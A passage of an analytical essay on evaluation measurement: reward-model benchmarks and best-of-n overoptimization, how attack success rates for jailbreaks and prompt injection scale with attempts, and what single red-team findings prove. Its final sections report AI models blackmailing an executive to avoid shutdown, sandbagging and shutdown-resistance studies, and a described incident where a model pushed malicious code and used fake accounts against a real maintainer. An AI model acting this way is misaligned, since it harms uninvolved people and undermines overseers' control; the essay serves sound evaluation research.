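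The paper's explanation is that correct answers score higher on average, but most of the very highest-scoring answers may still be incorrect. For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for incorrect ones. The reward model then ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one 81% of the time.

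| Answers drawn (n) | Chance that the top-scoring answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 73% |
| 16 | 67% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

A developer who knew only the 81% figure would have no reason to expect the collapse.

### When the same scorer selects and grades

Using the same reward model to pick and grade answers hides the problem completely, because the average top score can only rise as the pool grows. In the earlier example where quality and error had equal variance, the top-scoring of 100 answers had an average score of 3.55 but an average quality of 1.77. A second judge whose errors were independent of the first's would give that answer 1.77 on average, which would halve the reported result.

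A second judge helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If the two judges' errors have the same variance, and half of that variance comes from shared mistakes, the second judge would score the answer 2.66 on average, which removes only half of the overstatement.

Models with a common origin are likely to share some errors. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) had reward models rank answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model, called its base model. The reward models ranked answers from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Human judges don't automatically solve the problem. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that if human approval is used for both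 training and final evaluation, the failures in each will be correlated.

Reusing test questions produces a similar error, as in Hu and Tang's self-improvement loops, where the questions that selected the rewrites also graded them.

For mathematics, researchers can replace the second judge with the correct answers. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, using 14 reward models to select from up to 1,024 answers to each of 500 problems. For each reward model, they plotted two curves against the strength of selection, one for the model's own scores and one for the accuracy of the selected answers. They defined the degree of overoptimization, γ, as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve. A γ of 0 would mean that the reward model's scores accurately reflected the improvement.

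Reward models with a low γ also tended to produce better results, both in best-of-64 selection and in reinforcement learning. But measuring γ takes more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model, so Kim and colleagues looked for a smaller test that would predict it.

### Which benchmarks predict the result of selection?

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its pairwise accuracy, which is how often it gives the higher score to the answer known to be better in a pair. RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark of this kind, pairs correct mathematical solutions written by people with incorrect ones from a version of GPT-4 that was not trained on human preferences.

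Kim and colleagues compared 16 ways of building such a test. The table lists six, with the share of the variation in γ that each test's scores account for (r²). Each range covers two language models that wrote the answers and two measures of real quality (correctness and the scores of a strong reward model).

| Better answers | Worse answers | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One from GPT-4 without preference training | 0.01–0.03 |
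| One from GPT-4o | One from Gemma 2 27B | 0.39–0.50 |
| One from GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | 0.60–0.82 |
| One from GPT-4o | Three versions of one GPT-4o answer in different styles | 0.07–0.21 |
| One from GPT-4o | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.74–0.92 |
| Three from randomly chosen models | Three from randomly chosen models | 0.84–0.94 |

The RewardBench design in the first row predicted almost nothing. Length may be part of the reason. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and a model's step-by-step solutions averaged 407, so a reward model could distinguish them by length without checking any mathematics.

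*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an image-caption reward model that learned a shortcut of this kind. Its training data paired human captions with model-written ones, and it learned to recognise human authorship. On a benchmark where models had written both answers, this shortcut biased it towards the wrong one.

In the best designs in the table, the reward model must rank every better answer above every worse one, and the answers come from many models. This is closer to best-of-n, where a single overrated answer can spoil the selection. With only 14 reward models, an r² of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.71 to 0.97. The winner's curse also applies to the best of 16 designs, but it is too small to explain the gap between the first and last rows.

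Results outside mathematics were weaker. Kim and colleagues tested whether best-of-16 selection with each of nine reward models led to correct refusals of harmful requests and correct compliance with harmless ones. Scores on RM-Bench, which tests resistance to differences in style, had a strong negative correlation with this outcome. Scores on the researchers' own test had a rank correlation with it of just over 0.6, but r² was not statistically significant. They attribute the instability of the safety results to the language model that judged the answers.

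### Choosing from four

Malik and colleagues' RewardBench 2 replaces most pairs of answers with sets of four, only one of which is correct, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished questions from real users. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Reward models score lower on sets of four answers than on pairs partly because they have to rank the right answer above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks 70% of pairs correctly would do this only 34% of the time if its errors were independent. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, reports 70% pairwise accuracy for one leading reward model and a best score of 49% on sets of four. It presents the gap as a sign that reward models can't reliably find the best answer, which is true, but 49% is no worse than their pairwise accuracy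 would suggest.

To test whether the new scores predict the results of selection, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose from 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests. The correlation between benchmark scores and the accuracy of the chosen answers was 0.87. This is strong evidence that the benchmark is useful for best-of-16, but some of the conditions made a high correlation more likely. The reward models ranged from very poor to very good, and the researchers deliberately generated the answers with a fairly weak language model. Stronger models got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice of reward model mattered less, and results on the different tests no longer agreed.

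The benchmark also misses flaws that appear only in much larger pools. The reward model in the invented example above would choose the correct answer over three incorrect ones 58% of the time, more than twice the rate of guessing. But it would pick a wrong answer 91% of the time when choosing from a pool of 1,000.

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, studied which answers a reward-model test should contain. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the others as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. Pairwise accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different results.

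The most informative pairs for best-of-n compare a middling answer with a poor one, while those for reinforcement learning compare a top answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning pushed the model's answers further towards the top of the range, so errors there mattered more. By the same reasoning, a developer who plans to select from thousands of answers needs a test with more top-scoring answers than a developer who plans to select from ten.

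### Good at selecting, bad at training

Benchmark accuracy is a poorer guide to how well a reward model works in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model averaged 54.1 on a set of tasks before training. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised this average only to 54.5, while one with a benchmark score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2. Yet the reward model with the highest benchmark score was also the best of the 17 at picking from 16 answers.

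Training results differed mainly by whether the reward model suited the language model. Nine competent reward models came from the same family as the language model and had trained on similar prompts. All nine raised the language model's average to between 59.5 and 60.7, whatever their benchmark scores. The other five competent reward models came from a different family or had trained on different prompts, and they did worse despite high benchmark scores. Across these 14 reward models, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.7 between benchmark score and training result. The correlation is negative because of the five mismatched models, so it doesn't mean that accuracy itself is harmful.

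Other studies also find weak or negative correlations. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation between top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench and the results of training with those models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four small language models with 13 reward models each and measured improvement with a reward model not used in training. The correlation between this improvement and the 13 reward models' ranking accuracy was below 0.4, and in some settings negative.

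Shang and colleagues argue that ranking accuracy counts harmless errors. Reinforcement learning mainly makes answers more likely if they score above the model's current average, so misranking two answers that score below it usually changes little. Some errors even help. If a model often gives a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one, training can get stuck on the mediocre answer, and a reward model that underrates it can speed up progress. When the researchers stopped counting errors among below-average answers, the measure usually predicted results better, but its correlations with them stayed below 0.4.

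They also prove, in a simplified setting, that errors on sufficiently rare answers have almost no effect on reinforcement learning over a limited period. The same errors can still determine which answer best-of-n selects from a large pool.

### What pairwise accuracy is good for

Pairwise accuracy is exactly the right measure for choosing between two answers. If each answer is correct with probability p, and the reward model ranks a fraction a of mixed pairs correctly, the selected answer is correct with probability

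p² + 2p(1 − p)a.

With p = 0.5 and a = 0.81, this comes to 66%. The test pairs have to resemble the pairs the reward model will score in use. Pairwise accuracy also suits tasks without extreme selection, such as labelling ordinary pairs of answers for later training.

For larger pools, benchmark scores can still help developers choose between reward models. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that reward models with higher scores on its benchmark produced larger gains from best-of-n in programming and mathematics. Very low scores can also identify reward models that work badly in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues deliberately trained three bad reward models, which scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 on their benchmark. Language models trained with them averaged 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, well below those trained with the nine well-matched reward models.

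Speed is another argument for benchmarks. RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters, while each of the PPO experiments took two days on 16 processors. A developer can use the benchmark to discard poor reward models, then test the few that remain at the pool size planned for the product, with a different judge grading the selected answers.

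## What does an attack success rate mean when attackers get many tries?

Red teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this is usually the share of harmful goals the attackers achieved, rather than the share of attacks that worked, and that researchers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. Suppose a red team makes 50 tries at each of 100 goals. If 50 of its 5,000 tries succeed, spread over 30 goals, it can report a success rate of 1% (of tries) or 30% (of goals).

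### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova and colleagues compare red teaming with a clinical trial. The survival rate in a trial describes the patients who took part, but doctors want to know about future patients. A red team's results on 100 goals are likewise useful mainly as evidence about goals and answers it did not test.

A red team has to specify four things to make clear what its attack success rate estimates. The first is a distribution of harmful goals, such as the harmful requests a service receives in a month. The second is a criterion for success, including whether a vague or useless answer to a harmful request counts. The third is the attacker's conditions, including which safeguards are running and whether the attacker can practise on the same model. The fourth is a rule for combining several tries at one goal into a single verdict.

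Let p(g) be the chance that one try achieves goal g. If tries at the same goal are independent, the one-shot rate and the any-of-k rate are

α₁ = E[p(g)]

α_k = E[1 − (1 − p(g))^k],

where E is the average over goals drawn from the distribution. Both are legitimate estimands, but a difference between one system's α₁ and another's α₁₀₀ doesn't show which system is safer.

Researchers who test a set of attack prompts can either count a goal as achieved if any prompt in the set works on it, or report the success rate of the single best prompt across all goals. If each of ten prompts works on a different tenth of the goals, the first method gives 100% and the second gives 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues found published studies that use the name "Top-1" for both.

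The second rule is also subject to the winner's curse if researchers use the same goals to choose the best prompt and to measure its success. If 50 prompts each truly worked half the time and were tested on 100 goals with independent sampling errors, the best prompt would appear to work about 61% of the time.

### One answer against the best of 392

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared a new attack with an older one on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. They reported success rates of 0.89 for the new attack and 0.31 for the older one, and concluded that the new attack was more effective.

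Chouldechova and colleagues worked out how Huang's team had measured each attack's success rate. For the new attack, the team drew 392 answers to each harmful request, eight under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model picked the answer that looked most like a success, and a separate judge model decided whether it was one. For the older attack, the team drew one answer per request.

If each try at a request has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. The different numbers of tries could therefore explain the whole gap between 0.31 and 0.89. Chouldechova and colleagues say this is like comparing two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. The new attack might still be better, but we can't tell from these two numbers. The older attack had generated 500 candidate prompts for each request, so a fairer test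 would have tried 392 of them and counted a success if any of them worked.

### The same average, spread differently

Chouldechova and colleagues then reran the experiment to separate the effect of the sampling settings from the effect of repeated tries. They used the original 100 requests and drew 49 answers to each under every setting. On the 13B model, one-shot success stayed near 0.2 under most settings and changed noticeably only when sampling was most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 answers rose as sampling became more random. Huang's team had concluded that some settings make a model more vulnerable, but this was mostly untrue of the 13B model when it gave a single answer. One-shot success rose more clearly on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat.

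The any-of-49 rate can rise while the one-shot rate stays flat because the risk spreads over more requests. Suppose that under one setting, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do. Under a more random setting, the first 20 succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. The one-shot rate is 20% under both settings, but the any-of-49 rate rises from 20% to 94%.

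As with pass@k, calculating the any-of-k rate from the average chance of success overestimates it when some goals are harder than others. If tries are independent, the true rate is therefore at most 1 − (1 − α₁)^k, where α₁ is the average chance of success on one try. The difference between this maximum and the measured rate indicates how unevenly the risk is spread across goals.

### Asking the same thing fifty times

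Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attacks on eight models. They counted a goal as achieved if any of about 50 tries worked, but they measured the baseline rate for unmodified requests with only one answer per request.

Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline the same number of tries. They sampled 50 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat to each of Chu's 160 unmodified requests, using highly random sampling, and got at least one success on 83% of the requests. The best attack in Chu's study had achieved 88% on this model, and most of the others less than 60%. The figures are only roughly comparable because the two teams used different judges, although Chouldechova's team expects the judges would mostly agree. Chouldechova's team recommends that anyone who reports an any-of-k rate for a new attack also show that it beats k plain repetitions of the request.

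The Llama 2 models date from 2023, so these rates are weak evidence of how current models would respond. The same counting problem would arise with any model that gives varying answers.

The 83% also calls for some caution because many of the 160 requests were not very harmful. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu's team reported one-shot success rates on unmodified requests of 31% to 52% across models, and 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in the "political activities" category with the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Complying would clearly have broken the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Yet Chu's team had taken a success rate of over 80% in this category as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were failing to follow the policy.

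A model that refused every harmful request and answered every harmless one would still have a high attack success rate on such a list. Comparing categories can also mislead. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about hate speech are extreme, a difference between the two success rates may reflect only the choice of requests.

### When the judge is wrong

Red teams usually have a language model or a simple program decide which answers count as successes. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true one-shot rate is α, the expected measured rate is

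E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, A and B, whose measured rates differ by 14 percentage points. The judge is equally accurate on both. (The true and false positive rates in the table follow from the other figures.)

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True one-shot rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
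| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge makes as many mistakes on A's answers as on B's, but on A it more often misses a success and on B it more often reports a false one. A single accuracy figure for the judge would not reveal this. If people label a sample of answers from each system, the red team can estimate both error rates and solve the equation for the true rate:

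α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system B, this gives (0.60 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 50%.

Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noticed that their judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive way of responding safely as compliance, a mistake that was rare on other models. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. When this team attacked two other Claude models, the success rate according to a rule-based judge was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to a judge built on ChatGPT, it was 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

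The same problem affects comparisons between attacks. Some attacks make a model produce confused or invented text, which commonly used judges can mistake for real help. An attack that triggers more of these mistakes will look more effective than it is.

### False positives add up

When attackers get many tries, a judge's errors can make a safe model appear almost defenceless. Suppose a model never complies with a harmful request, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers. The measured attack success rate for a single try would be 1%. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the measured rate of at least one success would be 10% over ten tries, 63% over 100 and 98% over 392.

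As with real successes, extra tries raise the measured rate much less if the mistakes cluster on a few requests, so a red team has to check for clustering.

When a judge misses some successful attacks, the measured success rate is too low, but the relative error shrinks as attackers get more tries. If every goal has a 5% chance of success per try and the judge misses half of the successes, the measured rate for one try is 2.5%, half the true rate. The measured rate of at least one success in 100 tries is 92%, and the true rate is 99.4%.

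This makes hand-checking efficient. In a test with 100 tries at each of 100 goals, a judge with a 1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 100 of the 10,000 answers. Someone can remove these errors by reading every flagged answer, without reading the rest. Successes the judge missed usually have little effect on the any-of-100 rate, unless they are the only successes for their goals.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document of test results released with the model in November 2025, describes one automated grader as prone to false positives but very unlikely to miss a successful attack. Anthropic therefore considers the resulting rates conservative. This is reasonable for a single model, since the true rate is probably lower than the measured one. A comparison between two models could still be unfair, because the grader might produce more false positives on one of them.

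### Claude Opus 4.5 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

That system card also illustrates how success grows with the number of attempts. It covers tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as a web page or an email. In one test, run by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate was 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10 and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

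If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would have been 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rate was close to this at ten attempts but far below it at a hundred. Either some goals were much harder to achieve than others, or attempts at the same goal tended to fail together, for example because they relied on similar ideas.

Results for up to 100 attempts don't show whether a model's vulnerability has a hard limit or whether a more persistent attacker would almost always succeed. A hard limit fits the figures well. If 37% of the goals were impossible and each attempt at the other 63% had a 7.5% chance of success, the rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%, and more attempts would achieve nothing further. The figures fit almost as well if 62% of the goals had a 7.6% chance per attempt and the other 38% had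 a 0.03% chance. The rate would then reach 72% after 1,000 attempts and 98% after 10,000.

The attacks were also unusually strong. Gray Swan took them from a competition in which thousands of skilled people attacked leading models, and kept those that had worked on several models. The average attack from the competition would probably have succeeded less than 4.7% of the time. But the attacks were fixed, and an attacker who adapted to Opus 4.5 in particular might do better. Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones.

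For this reason, Anthropic also tested its models against an automated attacker that refined its attempts as it went. The table gives the results for coding tasks, along with the rate expected if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success. "Extended thinking" means the model reasons at length before acting.

| Model | 1 attempt | 200 attempts | 200 attempts if chances were equal and independent |
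|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, extended thinking | 0.3% | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.5, standard | 0.7% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sonnet 4.5, extended thinking | 17.7% | 70.0% | over 99.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, standard | 29.9% | 87.5% | over 99.9% |

Learning from failed attempts should raise an attacker's 200-attempt rate. Even so, all four rates are well below the equal-chance figure, so the differences between goals must have been large.

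The table also shows how much the choice of k affects a comparison. With extended thinking, the attack success rate against Sonnet is about 59 times the rate against Opus at one attempt and seven times at 200. Neither ratio is correct in general. Because a success rate can't exceed 100%, the ratio between two any-of-k rates has to shrink once the more vulnerable model's rate approaches that limit.

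In tests where the model operated a computer, the success rates for 200 attempts were all multiples of one-fourteenth, which suggests that there were only 14 scenarios. Standard Opus 4.5 without extra safeguards had a rate of 28.6%, or four of 14 scenarios, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 55%. For Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, extra safeguards lowered the one-attempt rate from 14.2% to 9.1%, but the 200-attempt rate rose from 85.7% to 92.9%. That rise is a difference of one scenario and could easily be chance. A more precise estimate for scenarios in general would require more scenarios, not more attempts at the same 14.

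### Comparing models across 2026

Later models resist these attacks much better. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, was around 0.1% at one attempt. At 100 attempts it was 4.8%, or 6.1% with extended thinking, according to *Section 8*, an online summary of the model's system card. Those figures cover only indirect attacks, in which the instructions are hidden in outside material. The Opus 4.5 card has one chart for indirect attacks and another that adds direct ones and shows higher rates. Only the first chart is comparable with the Mythos Preview figures.

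Anthropic has since replaced the benchmark because its models had nearly reached the best possible score. TechFeed describes the successor, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government AI institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The system card for Claude Opus 5 reports attack success rates for 1 and 15 attempts.

| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
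| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

These two models faced the same benchmark with the same numbers of attempts, so their attack success rates can be compared without adjusting for attempts. The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 63% for Opus 4.5 aren't comparable, because both the attacks and the number of attempts changed. Opus 5 is very probably more robust, but the gap between these two figures doesn't measure how much more.

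A change in the attacker can also make a newer model look worse. In the computer tests, attacks on Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had a success rate of 0% after 200 attempts. The rate for Opus 4.6 was 78.6% after the same number of attempts, again with extended thinking and without safeguards, as VentureBeat reported in 2026. Opus 4.6 may have been more vulnerable, but Anthropic had said in the Opus 4.5 card that it would develop stronger attacks for this test, so the increase may be due as much to the attacks as to the model.

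The denominator can change too. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a web browsing agent, it gave an automated attacker 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic's page on prompt injection defences reports success rates of 8.0% without safeguards and 1.4% with the newest ones. These rates are the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attacks the model encountered, not the share of environments in which any of the 100 attempts worked. The figures for Mythos Preview instead count the environments in which at least one attack worked, which gives 0.68% for Mythos Preview (one environment of 148) and 80.41% for Opus 4.6. A chart of 8.0%, 80.41% and 0.68% would show a tenfold rise followed by a steep fall, but part of that pattern could come from the change in denominator. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successes against Opus 5 in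 129 browser scenarios, which is a rate of zero by either measure.

Summaries can easily lose such details. One VentureBeat table comparing developers' red teaming lists the 4.7% for Opus 4.5 as its one-attempt rate in coding, although Anthropic's coding results for one attempt were 0.3% and 0.7%. The same row gives 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5, with a note that this was before OpenAI patched the model. Readers can't tell from that row how the two models compare.

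### When it makes sense to count many tries

Any-of-k rates can exaggerate a weakness, but they also describe a real threat. People who want something harmful from a model don't usually stop after one refusal, and software can make thousands of tries with little effort. If the attacker needs only one success, the defender needs to know the chance of at least one. A developer who reported only that Opus 4.5 resisted 95.3% of single attacks would leave out that, given a hundred attempts, at least one succeeded 63% of the time.

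This argument assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. An attacker who tricks an agent into sending money will see the money arrive, but one who asks for a dangerous procedure 100 times and gets only one correct answer may not be able to tell which one it is. The any-of-100 rate would then overstate the danger, for the same reason that pass@k overstates the usefulness of a model whose answers nobody can check.

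A success rate over k tries also assumes that nothing stops the attacker from trying again. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, and the developer detects 10% of failed tries and closes the account. An attacker with one account has about a 9% chance of succeeding before the account is closed, compared with a 63% chance over a hundred tries if the developer closed no accounts. With ten accounts, the chance is 62%. The right value of k therefore depends on the developer's monitoring and on how easily people can open new accounts, as well as on the model.

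For attacks on many people at once, the one-shot rate is more informative. If a million agents each read a web page containing a hidden instruction that works 0.2% of the time, about 2,000 of them will follow it. The expected number is the same whether all the agents are slightly vulnerable or a few are very vulnerable, so the any-of-k rate is not needed for this estimate.

### What makes two rates comparable

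Chouldechova and colleagues argue that success rates can be compared only if their estimands are comparable and each rate is a valid estimate of its estimand. They found that many studies define their success rates ambiguously and publish code that leaves out the calculation, so readers often can't check even the first condition.

To allow a comparison, a red team has to report how it chose the goals, how many there were, what counted as a success, and which model version, safeguards and sampling settings it tested. It also needs to report whether the attacker could adapt to that model, how many tries each goal received, and whether those tries repeated one prompt or used different ones. It should give the judge's two error rates separately for each model and each attack, because an average would hide the kind of difference that separated systems A and B.

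Not all of these details have to match. Two teams might need different judges for English and French, but they could still estimate the same quantity if they applied the same definition of harm. Even with the same judge and list of requests, a comparison is not valid if the judge makes different errors on the two models.

The most useful thing to publish is the number of successes and tries for every goal. Suppose a team made 100 tries at each of 100 goals. It succeeded on 60 tries for each of five goals, on four tries for each of another 25, and never for the remaining 70. From those counts, readers could use the unbiased formula for pass@k to calculate a one-shot rate of 4%, an any-of-10 rate of 14% and an any-of-100 rate of 30%, then compare whichever rate matched another team's number of tries. If the team published only the 30%, readers couldn't calculate the other rates. Chouldechova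 and colleagues ran new experiments for their case studies because earlier teams hadn't recorded data in enough detail to reanalyse.

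## Does finding a failure show how common it is?

Suppose a red team finds a prompt that makes a model sabotage a user's code. People could cite this as evidence that the model can sabotage code, that it often does so in ordinary use, or that sabotage is the worst thing it will do. The finding supports these claims about possibility, frequency and the worst case to very different degrees.

Let p(x) be the chance that the model fails on input x, and let D be the distribution of inputs it receives in use. The possibility claim is that p(x) is more than negligible for at least one x, and one failure that other people can reproduce is enough to prove it. "More than zero" would be too weak, because a model that samples its tokens at random gives almost any text some tiny probability.

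A model's overall failure rate is the average of p(x), its probability of failing on prompt x, over D, the distribution of prompts users send. A red team can measure p(x) for a prompt it finds, but its search doesn't reveal how often users send that prompt or others like it. Suppose the model always fails on the prompt. This adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate if the prompt makes up a tenth of the traffic and almost nothing if it makes up a billionth, but the red team's finding would be the same in both cases.

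The worst-case claim is that no input leads to more than a given level of harm. If the red team rates its finding 6 on a ten-point scale of harm, the worst case is at least 6. More searching can raise this lower bound, but it can't produce an upper bound unless it covers every possible input.

The effort needed to find a failure sometimes indicates how common it is. If testers typing ordinary requests run into a failure within ten tries, it is probably common, because their tries resemble a random sample. If a program needs a million tries to find one failure, that is weaker evidence that the failure is rare, because the program may have been searching in the wrong place.

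### Talking apes and scheming models

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI "scheming" often overlooks these distinctions. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people want from the system. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" when she saw a swan, and seemed to have invented a new phrase. But researchers had not worked out how often such combinations would appear by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim to make the correct signs.

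A well-known anecdote about GPT-4 has a similar weakness. OpenAI reported in the model's system card that it tried to hire a worker through the website TaskRabbit to get past a test that blocks bots, and that it pretended to be blind. According to Summerfield and colleagues, people who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Summerfield's team also criticises studies for lacking control conditions. In one study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. That result is equally good evidence that models follow instructions. In other studies, researchers give a model a goal, tell it to shut down before it has finished, and report that it sometimes resists. Summerfield's team suggests testing the same conflict with a harmless subject, such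 as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also telling it that another is better. If models waver just as often over desserts, their resistance to shutdown is poor evidence of a drive to survive.

Some of the criticised researchers had been careful about what they claimed. A study of simulated insider trading described its one example as an "existence proof" and drew no conclusion about how likely the behaviour was in practice. Other people later cited such results as stronger evidence than they were.

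Defenders of these demonstrations have two main replies. The first is that one kind of failure can be enough to cause severe harm, so it is worth knowing that it can happen even if it rarely does. Anthropic makes a practical version of this argument in a 2026 collection of case studies. It argues that once researchers have found an agent altering records or hiding a code change, developers can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them.

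The other reply is that rare failures recur at scale, but this argument depends on the failure rate. If companies give agents ten million tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in a million tasks will happen about ten times a day, while one that occurs once in a trillion tasks will happen about once every 270 years. Showing that a failure can happen doesn't establish its rate, so anyone who argues from scale needs the frequency measurements that Summerfield and colleagues ask for.

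### Blackmail in 96% of runs

The dispute is often about *Agentic Misalignment*, a study Anthropic published in 2025. The study gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 of 100 runs. The rates for the five models Anthropic featured most prominently ranged from 79% to 96%.

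The Jerusalem Post reported misconduct "in as many as 96% of tested scenarios". The 96% is the share of repeated runs of a single scenario that ended in blackmail, and it was the highest rate in that experiment. It estimates p(x) for one x that the researchers had designed to produce the behaviour. Estimating how often blackmail would occur in use also requires knowing how often a real agent faces the threat of replacement, holds a damaging secret about the person responsible, and sees no other way out, all at once. If that happened in one task in ten million, a 96% rate would add about one case of blackmail per ten million tasks.

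The researchers were open about much of this. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints parts of their post, in which they said they knew of no such case in real use. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the researchers also acknowledged in the study's supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure.

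In the study's control condition, which removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict between the model's goal and the company's, no model resorted to blackmail. This is good evidence that the threat and the conflict caused the blackmail in this scenario, but it doesn't show that the scenario is typical.

The researchers also told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. So the model was not simply playing along with an obvious fiction. But the model's own conclusion determined which group each run fell into, and whatever led to that conclusion may also have affected its decision about blackmail.

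Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. By then the scenarios were well known, so better behaviour in them is weaker evidence of how models behave in new situations than it would have been in 2025.

### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, a model did act against real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring hacking ability with exercises in which a model must retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off some safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to press him to accept it. He did not accept it, and AISI found no resulting harm. In its first account, AISI wrote that the behaviour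 was "possible, sustained, and new". This was a claim about what can happen, which is all that one case could support.

AISI's *Incident Report* counts 122 runs of the exercise, 10 of which included unsanctioned action on the live internet. Nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) attributes the remaining case to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had 35 runs. It also reports that the instructions for some of the exercises mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits. A rate from tasks like these doesn't measure how often models take unsanctioned action in ordinary work, or even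 in well-designed hacking exercises.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the incident with every outside service simulated (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). When a task produces more text than a model can handle, software replaces the earlier text with a summary and the model continues from there. The researchers produced such a summary from the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They then added up to 16 facts to it at a time, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the model was on the real internet.

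Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%, 95% interval 4% to 30%). The researchers separately asked the model about its situation. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Its answers were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would cause real harm.

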